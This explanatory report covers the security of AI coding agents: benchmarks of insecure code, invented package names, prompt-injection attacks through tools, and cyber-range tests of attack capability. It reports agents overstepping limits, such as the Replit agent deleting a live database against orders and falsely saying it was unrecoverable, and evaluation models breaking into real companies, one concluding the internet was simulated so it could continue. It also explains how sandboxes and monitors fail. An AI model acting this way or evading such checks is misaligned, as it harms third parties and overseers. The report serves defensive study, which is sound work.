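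Cross-site scripting has a standard fix that modern web frameworks apply by default, so a model can avoid the flaw by copying recent code. But to prevent log injection, the model has to follow a user's text through several functions to the place where the program logs it. Some of the very low scores may also come from the grading. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) points out that scanners that check code without running it raise false alarms and miss whole classes of flaw.

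### Tests that attack the finished program

Academic benchmarks increasingly run the programs that models write and attack them. They also test whether the programs work, because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities.

BaxBench, from February 2025, tests models on writing 28 kinds of web application back end (the part that runs on the server), each in 14 frameworks, and then runs attacks written by experts against the programs. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced working programs 60% of the time, but no model produced programs that both worked and resisted the attacks more than 35% of the time. That 35% is an upper bound on how often the models wrote working, secure programs, because a program that resists these attacks may have other flaws.

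*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes SusVibes, a benchmark that gives agents 186 requests for features in real Python projects. SWE-agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of the requests, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable.

These figures are out of date, but the gap between working and secure code has persisted in more recent models. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., October 2026) reports results for six models on 450 tasks. The researchers took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the surrounding code at three scales, from a single function to a whole section of the project. Agents then had to rewrite the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Depending on the model, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked. The best model, Claude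 Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks.

The models did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure. A careful programmer checks that data fits the space set aside for it whether or not anyone mentions security. The models did worst where the defence depends on an unstated policy. The figure was 18.3% for access control, the weakness in the library's loan page, and 0.7% for information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold.

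One attempt by the model Kimi-K3 shows that an agent can work thoroughly and still write insecure code. The model had to rebuild a service that imports data from uploaded archives. It read eleven other files, wrote its own tests, found and fixed a fault with corrupt archives, and ended with 33 checks. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the uploaded files with a tool that doesn't guard against malicious content. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe version of the same tool.

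Code that models memorized in training inflated some SWE-bench scores, and it can also reintroduce old vulnerabilities. Security experts audited 120 of the failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including the vulnerability.

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary software has flaws, because Wu and colleagues chose tasks where a known vulnerability had already occurred, and favoured difficult ones. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code 86.7% of the time on a different set of 48 tasks. The difference in results is probably due much more to the choice of tasks than to the choice of model.

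### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that a developer's computer downloads by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes invent plausible package names. If nobody has registered the name, the download fails and does little harm. But anyone can register an unclaimed name, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish malicious code under them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

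In 2024, commercial models invented 5.2% of the package names they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. The lowest rate was about the same as the lowest in 2024. The only open-weight model tested had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the commercial models, although the two Claude models did better. Smaller models that people run on their own computers may still do worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 21.7% of the names from such models, but half of the flagged names existed, so about 11% were invented.

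Churilov also checked how often somebody registers these names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had an owner about six months later, and at least one of those packages had contained malware. Another 23 names that the models suggested had carried malware before the registries removed it. Registration alone doesn't prove bad intent, because defenders reserve names too. A list of 104 names that all five models invent was accidentally public during those months, but people registered only one of them. With so few names, the study could have detected only a large effect of publication.

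The experiment used single answers, and an agent may do better because it can search the registry or react to a failed download. Neither protects the agent once an attacker has registered the package name, because the download then succeeds. A team can reduce the risk by letting agents install only packages from an approved list.

### Are people any safer?

The benchmarks can't be used to compare the security of code written by agents and by people. SusVibes includes only features that a human programmer once wrote insecurely, so the people failed every task because of how the tasks were chosen. Veracode's tests have no human comparison group. A fair test would give people and agents the same requests, without mentioning security to either, and then attack both sets of programs.

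The closest comparison between coding agents and competent engineers is a 2023 Stanford experiment on people who use AI. According to The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026), developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident that it was secure. Assistants at the time mostly suggested code for the developer to accept, so the experiment provides little evidence about today's agents.

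Even if agents write code with fewer vulnerabilities per line, they can add more vulnerabilities in total. Suppose a team used to write 10,000 lines of code a month with one vulnerability per 1,000 lines, or ten a month. With agents, it writes 80,000 lines a month with one vulnerability per 2,000 lines, or 40 a month. To keep the total at ten, the vulnerability rate would have to fall to an eighth of its original level. If reviewers can still read only 10,000 lines a month, the other 70,000 go unread.

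The eightfold increase matches Anthropic's own figure for merged code, and most companies have probably seen much less. AI writes about half of the code in organizations that have adopted AI coding tools, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The total also exaggerates the danger if much of the extra code is for small internal tools, because a vulnerability in a script that only its author runs matters far less than one in the library's public website.

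### Which remedies have measured effects

The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues reran four of their models with an extra sentence asking for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's share of results that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points each, and none of the three produced working code much less often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point.

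Other experiments found a trade-off between security and working code. In SusVibes, security hints reduced the share of working solutions by about seven points. On the 48 tasks, asking Claude Code for security raised the share of secure results from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share of working ones from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both secure and working rose by only about one point. A general reminder is probably still worth including, but it can't supply a missing policy. In Wu and colleagues' rerun, information exposure still ranked near the bottom. The engineer has to specify whether volunteers at the library may see borrowers' home addresses, because an agent can't work that out from the word "secure".

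Automatic scanning is quick and can check every change, but its benefit for agents' code is harder to show. Vonk reports that Veracode recommends a mid-range model with its scanner over a top model without one. If the same scanner is also used to measure security, the comparison is nearly circular, because code repaired until the scanner finds nothing will always pass. An independent test would scan and repair the code first, then attack the running program.

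*A second agent as reviewer* looks promising. Wu and colleagues found that the best of their six models solved 25.1% of the tasks securely, while 44.0% of the tasks were solved securely by at least one model, so the models clearly miss different things. A group of models could reach 44.0% only if something always picked the right version, and the study did not test an actual reviewer. Asking the same model again may help much less. On the 48 tasks, Claude Code succeeded 86.7% of the time on a single attempt, and at least one of five attempts succeeded on 87.5% of the tasks.

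Deliberate checking can help even when a model checks its own code. A method called SecGent, which has the model do this, raised Sonnet 5.5's result on those tasks to 93.3%. The gain amounts to about three of the 48 tasks, so it needs to be confirmed in a larger test. Models can also dismiss the problems they find. When Kimi-K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes decided the test was too strict and left the code unchanged.

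*Safer languages* prevent some flaws no matter who writes the code. Protection against memory errors was one reason for rewriting Bun in Rust. But agents handle memory safety best, and in any language, whoever writes the code must still specify which borrower may see which record. None of these studies isolates the effect of moving agents to a safer language. Vero and colleagues also found that models did worse in less popular frameworks, so agents might make new mistakes in an unfamiliar language, even a safer one.

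The most direct remedy for the loan page is a test that logs in as one borrower, requests another's record and passes only if the page refuses. The agent can write and run that test in seconds once the engineer has stated the rule. It would then have to fix the page before its work could pass, as it did with the reminder emails.

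## Coding agents that are hijacked or exceed their instructions

The flaw in the loan page does harm only after the library publishes the page, but an agent can also do damage while it is still working. It reads text written by strangers, can run commands, and often has access to passwords and keys. An attacker who gets text in front of the agent may be able to use its access. Agents have also broken into real companies' systems and deleted real data with no attacker involved.

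### Three conditions that are dangerous together

Suppose the library lets an agent start work on complaints as soon as they arrive. Someone submits a complaint that also asks the agent to send the password for the borrowers' database to an outside address. This attack is called a prompt injection, and it succeeds if the agent treats the request as part of its job and sends the password.

This theft requires all three conditions, so the library can prevent it by removing any one of them. If the agent reads only what the library's engineer writes, the request never reaches it. If the password isn't on the agent's machine, the agent has nothing to send. If the agent can't run commands, it can only write a reply, which the engineer might read before it goes anywhere.

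Ordinary programming tends to expose an agent to untrusted text while giving it access to secrets and the ability to run commands. The agent reads bug reports, web pages and the documentation of other people's packages. A developer's computer usually stores keys for repositories, cloud services and package registries, and an agent running under the developer's account can often read whatever the developer can. It also needs to run commands to test its work. In 2025 Simon Willison called a similar combination the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

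Other kinds of harm require fewer conditions. An agent can follow a stranger's instructions to add a vulnerability to its pull request even if it has no passwords. It can also delete the wrong files without having read anything from strangers.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

Databases have a reliable defence against SQL injection, a similar problem. The engineer sends the command and the user's text separately, and the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. The harness puts the engineer's request, the files and the stranger's complaint into one record, and the model processes all of it the same way.

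Developers mark which parts of the record come from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give the user's words more authority. But no ordinary program enforces that priority, so it can fail when planted text looks like a normal part of the task.

A model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file. A project's installation guide consists of instructions, and an error message may include a command that solves the problem. Even the honest borrower's complaint is a request for a change. Whether the agent should act on a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the engineer wanted, and the agent may not be able to tell from the text alone.

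### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate is a problem at scale. If 1,000 agents read a planted text that works 0.5% of the time, about five will obey it.

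How easily an agent can be hijacked also depends on the type of work it is doing. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests with an automated attacker that adapts its attempts. In coding tasks, the attacker never succeeded, even with 200 attempts at each scenario. When the model operated a computer through its screen, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

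If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 86% of the time (1 − 0.822¹⁰). The actual rate was lower even after 200 attempts, which suggests that some scenarios resisted almost every attempt while others failed easily. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how a particular company's setup would fare. The zero rate for coding is encouraging, but it comes from the model's developer and covers a limited set of scenarios. Both tests also predate the current models.

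### Two attacks through developers' tools

A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install. On 26 August 2025, attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a software building and testing tool that developers download millions of times a week. They had exploited a flaw in the project's automated processes to steal a key for publishing new versions. The malicious versions, which were available for about five hours, searched developers' computers for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

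Where the malware found Claude Code, Google's Gemini tool or Amazon Q, it ran the agent with approval prompts turned off and instructed it to help with the search. It then posted its findings to public repositories under the victims' names. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, counted 2,349 secrets in 1,079 repositories. The attackers later used stolen keys to make thousands of private repositories public.

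The attackers could already run code on these computers, so they didn't need a prompt injection to get in. Some of the agents refused to help, and the malware could collect many of the secrets without them. It is therefore unclear how much the agents added to the damage.

The Cline project, which develops an open-source coding agent, used a Claude-based agent to sort bug reports that anyone could submit. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a finding that a bug report could hijack this agent and eventually expose the keys for publishing Cline. Eight days later, someone used a stolen key to release an unauthorized version of Cline.

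That version installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. The version was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times. OpenClaw isn't malware, so the known damage was small, but whoever held the key could have distributed something much worse.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

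Lemkin's ban on changes was only text in the agent's record, and nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent that ignores an instruction while developing a program can destroy only test data.

### Anthropic's models in other people's systems

In the S-1 it filed in October 2026 to sell shares, Anthropic warned investors about its own use of agents. It said that misbehaviour by models it uses internally could lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Models had already broken into real systems during the company's tests.

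Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases the company found. The models' task was to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products. Anthropic added a fourth case in September.

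| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
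| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5's package was on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided the internet was fake, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

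In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the instructions had misled the models. By September it no longer accepted the models' stated beliefs at face value. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same results without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When the researchers reran the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

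The false instructions and the open connection made the attack possible, but these experiments suggest that the model also interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When the researchers reran the newest model from points in its record, it usually kept attacking, which weakens the July report's most reassuring finding, that this model stopped by itself. Opus 4.7 was easier to restrain and attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

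In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything. It found no sign that the models pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done. The models pursued the assigned task by means they should have rejected, as an agent does when it cheats on tests.

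An agent can cause harm without breaking into anything if its developers let it practise on live websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police false information about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, along with other unsanctioned actions on government websites.

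### Isolated machines and narrow permissions

The safest place for an agent is a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only what the task needs. For the late-fine bug, that would be a copy of the website's code and a database of invented borrowers. The agent could delete all of it without affecting anyone. But without internet access, it couldn't download a missing package or look up documentation. The engineer would have to supply these in advance or allow access to a short list of sites, each of which would be a possible way out of the sandbox.

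Isolation also fails when someone misconfigures it. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on the test environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now wants evaluators to check the isolation before every test and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision. Even a correctly configured environment may contain an unknown flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from one through such a flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

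Narrow permissions limit the damage if an agent escapes its sandbox or obeys an attacker. An agent that repairs the library's website can propose changes without having a key that can publish them. Anthropic advises evaluators to keep the keys for using its models outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read them. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what each agent may use, and the agent has to stop working whenever it needs something else.

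Securing a whole company takes far more work. In April 2026, before it knew of the incidents, Anthropic began a security programme that reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Even with this programme, the company overlooked tests run by outside partners. After the incidents, it also paused its cybersecurity evaluations and some of its higher-risk training.

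Better instructions take little effort to write. Anthropic now tells evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence is false, the model may conclude that whatever it can reach is part of the exercise. Evaluators should also confirm that each task is possible, because agents often look for other routes when the intended one is blocked. Even clear instructions can fail, as when the agent ignored Lemkin's.

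### Approval by people and by other models

Human approval is a weak defence when agents ask for it often, as Anthropic's experiment with professional testers showed. It also fails when agents don't ask, and the Nx malware started them with their approval prompts turned off. A team can reduce fatigue by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or publishing a package, but it has to identify those actions in advance.

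Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second model. In Anthropic's tests from March 2026, that model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. An agent that takes 500 harmless actions would be wrongly blocked about twice, which is far less tiring for the user than answering 500 approval requests. But a 17% miss rate is too high for the second model to be a live database's only protection.

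The second model can be fooled too, especially if it reads the same planted text as the first. Auto mode therefore hides the agent's reasoning and tool results from the second model, which receives mainly the user's messages and the proposed actions. This removes two sources of misleading text, but also information that might show why an action is dangerous. Cat Wu told Willison that Anthropic had hired several groups of outside testers to attack auto mode with prompt injections.

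Anthropic also checked how its monitors would have handled the three incidents it had studied in depth. Auto mode would have blocked two of them. New monitors that examine actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, though Anthropic built them after it knew what to look for. Another monitor, which reads the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

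### Logs

A log of an agent's actions can reveal harm that nobody noticed, though it can't prevent the first harmful command. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions. Anthropic found them only when it searched the records of 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident.

That search missed the January case because it left out some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened it to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed without finding any further cases as serious as the first four. Few companies could afford a search on that scale. Detailed logs can contain passwords and personal data that the agent handled, so the library would have to protect them as carefully as the borrowers' database.

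## What tests show about breaking into computer systems

The models in Anthropic's incidents reached real companies because evaluators had asked them to break into something. Developers and governments run such tests to learn how much a model could help an attacker. Scores rose very quickly in 2026, and two OpenAI models can now take over a well-defended practice network without human help. The tests are much weaker evidence of how those models would do against a company whose staff watch for intruders.

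### Why skill at coding carries over

The library's agent repaired the late fines by searching code it had never seen, guessing at a cause, running a small example and learning from the result. Finding the missing check in the loan page takes the same steps. The agent reads the code that fetches a record, suspects that it ignores who is logged in, tries it with two invented borrowers and looks at what comes back. Engineers use these steps to check that a program does everything it should, while attackers use them to look for anything it does that it shouldn't.

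Programming and writing exploits both provide quick, definite feedback, because an exploit either works or doesn't, much as code passes or fails a test. An agent that has learned to try again after a failure, or to write a small tool when it lacks one, can use those habits for either. Other parts of an attack, such as staying unnoticed or deciding what is worth stealing, have less in common with programming.

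When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it called the model's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result" of its general skill at coding and agentic work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company hadn't trained the model on security tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly takes a similar view of models in general, seeing their ability to carry out cyberattacks as a by-product of gains in autonomy and programming.

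The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Pretraining text presumably includes years of public reports on security flaws. Some of the old bugs that developers turn into training tasks will also have been vulnerabilities, so a model's training may have included security work that nobody labelled as such. Anthropic's statement also covers only one model, and OpenAI may have trained Astra differently.

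### Puzzles with a hidden answer

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. The designer hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness, and the model has to retrieve it. The puzzles are easy to score and come in graded levels of difficulty. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model could solve the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

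Each puzzle tests one skill in isolation. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists their other shortcomings as limited realism, limited complexity and little of the monitoring that defenders use. The solver also knows that a way in exists, so it makes sense to keep trying, while someone attacking a real system may be looking for a way in that doesn't exist.

### Flaws in real software

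Other tests use real programs. Epoch AI separates the two abilities they measure, finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it. A customer at the snack machine might notice that the refund button's timing is odd but never manage to get free chocolate. Epoch AI compared results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by the model's ability to carry an attack from a flaw to a complete break-in.

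Many of these benchmarks use flaws that are already public, so a model may have read about the answer in training, as happened with SWE-bench. The benchmarks also can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

The security company Irregular built FrontierCyber to avoid both problems. Its targets are current products with no deliberately planted flaws and no published solutions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's joint evaluation with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

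| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions people made in advance, and they were not very accurate. Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, and Sol did about equally well on all three lower levels. The zeros in the last row show that some targets were beyond both models, but the labels are a poor guide to which targets the next model will manage.

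During the tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws, including some in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date phone. Irregular is reporting them to the makers. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's usual protections, so that flaw alone wouldn't be enough to take over a browser with ordinary settings. The flaws are still stronger evidence of danger than any puzzle score, because other people are running the same software.

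But an attack on a company takes more than a flaw in one product. The intruder usually has to move from the first machine to one that holds something valuable, and recover when a step fails.

### The first simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, and a model has to work through all of it. AISI's first major range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers left a route for it to find.

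If a model completed each step 90% of the time, independently and without retries, it would finish all 32 steps only about 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 99% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, so these figures are only illustrative, but they may help explain why a modest improvement at each step can let a model that almost always failed succeed often.

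In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the AI Security Institute didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

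OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish The Last Ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had finished that range before.

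Both ranges were easier to break into than a well-run company's systems. They had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. In April the institute said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and it set out to build harder ranges.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardest of these so far, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and nobody deliberately built in a route for attackers. The model's goal is to gain control of a protected part of the network, and it receives no advice on how to do so.

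The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
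| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated fault in the test equipment. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test and passing it are different tasks. AISI hasn't published a time for human attackers on the same network.

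The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. At 78%, it would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record (0.78¹²). The difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker who can try again for $168.

Besides applying known methods, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had never seen a model do in its ranges. A coding agent follows the same routine when it looks for a bug, which fits the view that offensive skill grows out of general software ability. AISI says the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest level.

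### What made Zero Energy easier

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

Nobody was defending the network. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system looked into alerts or removed the intruder.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. Although they had no login details, they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network. The runs are therefore good evidence of how well the models can take over a network from within, but not of how well they can break in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

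Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds smaller caveats from the technical report. One of the operating system's protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also only to gain control, and a criminal who wants to steal a company's research or hold it to ransom has more to do after that.

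Other conditions may have held the models back. They had no internet access and no human guidance, and better tools or bigger budgets might have improved their results. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for the models' general ability. But the results don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because the lack of defenders and the setup error both made the task easier.

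### Is cyber ability rising as fast as coding ability?

AISI measures time horizons for cyber tasks much as METR does for software. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. METR's November 2026 figure for mostly software tasks was about 3.6 months. Over a year, doubling every 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.8, every 4.7 months by 5.9, and every 3.6 months by 10.

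AISI's February estimate is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, whereas METR uses 50%. This probably matters little, since AISI's earlier estimate was eight months at both levels. The dates matter more, because AISI's February estimate is nine months older than METR's and came before Mythos Preview, which exceeded the trend. The two figures therefore show that both abilities have been growing quickly and at an increasing rate, but not that coding is improving faster.

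AISI's trend also comes from runs limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit on the earlier ranges. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that raising such limits changes both how capable models appear and how fast they seem to improve.

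Results on the ranges appear to show a sudden jump rather than steady growth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, nearly completed The Last Ones but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Its successor succeeded in every completed run. Part of that jump may come from the scoring, because a run that gets most of the way to the final goal scores zero, the same as one that gets nowhere.

### Open-weight models

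Attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so testing it with safeguards off better reflects how they would use it. In mid-2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On The Last Ones the gap was about seven months, with GLM-5.2 reaching roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.5.

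If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, between March and June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, a later open model, still trailed the leading American closed models in a joint British and American evaluation. But AISI hadn't tuned its tests for open models and may have slightly underestimated them.

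Open models can also be very cheap. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.99⁷¹ ≈ 0.51). But if the model can't do one of the necessary steps, every attempt will fail. Repeated attempts against a real company would also give its defenders more chances to notice.

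### From a range to a real company

Suppose the library's parent council has a security team that checks alerts during the day. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. A team that noticed the intruder after eight hours and disconnected the affected machines could have stopped that run more than seven hours before it finished, but the fastest run would already have been over. Defenders who respond make a large difference only if they are quick, and attackers can choose to start when nobody is checking alerts, such as on a Friday night.

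GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, a skill that partly determines how long an intruder goes unnoticed. On Irregular's separate evasion tasks, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. Success on multi-stage attack scenarios rose much more, from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. This difference is consistent with the gains coming mainly from coding and persistence, which matter less for hiding from a defender. The 52% success rate isn't the chance of escaping notice at a particular company, because companies differ in what they monitor and how carefully.

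Making quick decisions may be another weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the older model performed worse when it had to decide quickly. On a network with no active defenders, an agent can take as long as it needs over each step, so Zero Energy doesn't show whether Astra has overcome this weakness.

Real networks also differ from the range in ways that could help attackers or defenders. Zero Energy is small, has no real users and runs entirely on the company's own machines, a setup AISI calls unusual today. A large company gives an intruder more to search through, and cloud services bring defences that the range lacked. But large companies also have forgotten machines, old software and employees who reuse passwords, while AISI's designers kept their network tidy, so a neglected network may well be easier to take over than Zero Energy.

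Irregular and AISI probably mean different things by "hardened". Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", which seems to conflict with AISI's result, since AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened. But Irregular tested individual products, some of them exceptionally well protected, whereas AISI tested a whole network that follows good practice. In a network, a model needs only one workable route, and the setup error gave it more places to look for one.

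The user's skill is the least studied factor. On Zero Energy, the model worked from a goal alone, so in principle its user needs no technical knowledge. But AISI's specialists had supplied the harness, a connection to the target and a model without safeguards. A novice would have to obtain all three and know how to use the access. An expert could do this and also steer the model away from dead ends. AISI didn't measure how much the models help a human attacker, so the results may overstate the danger from novices and understate the danger from experts.

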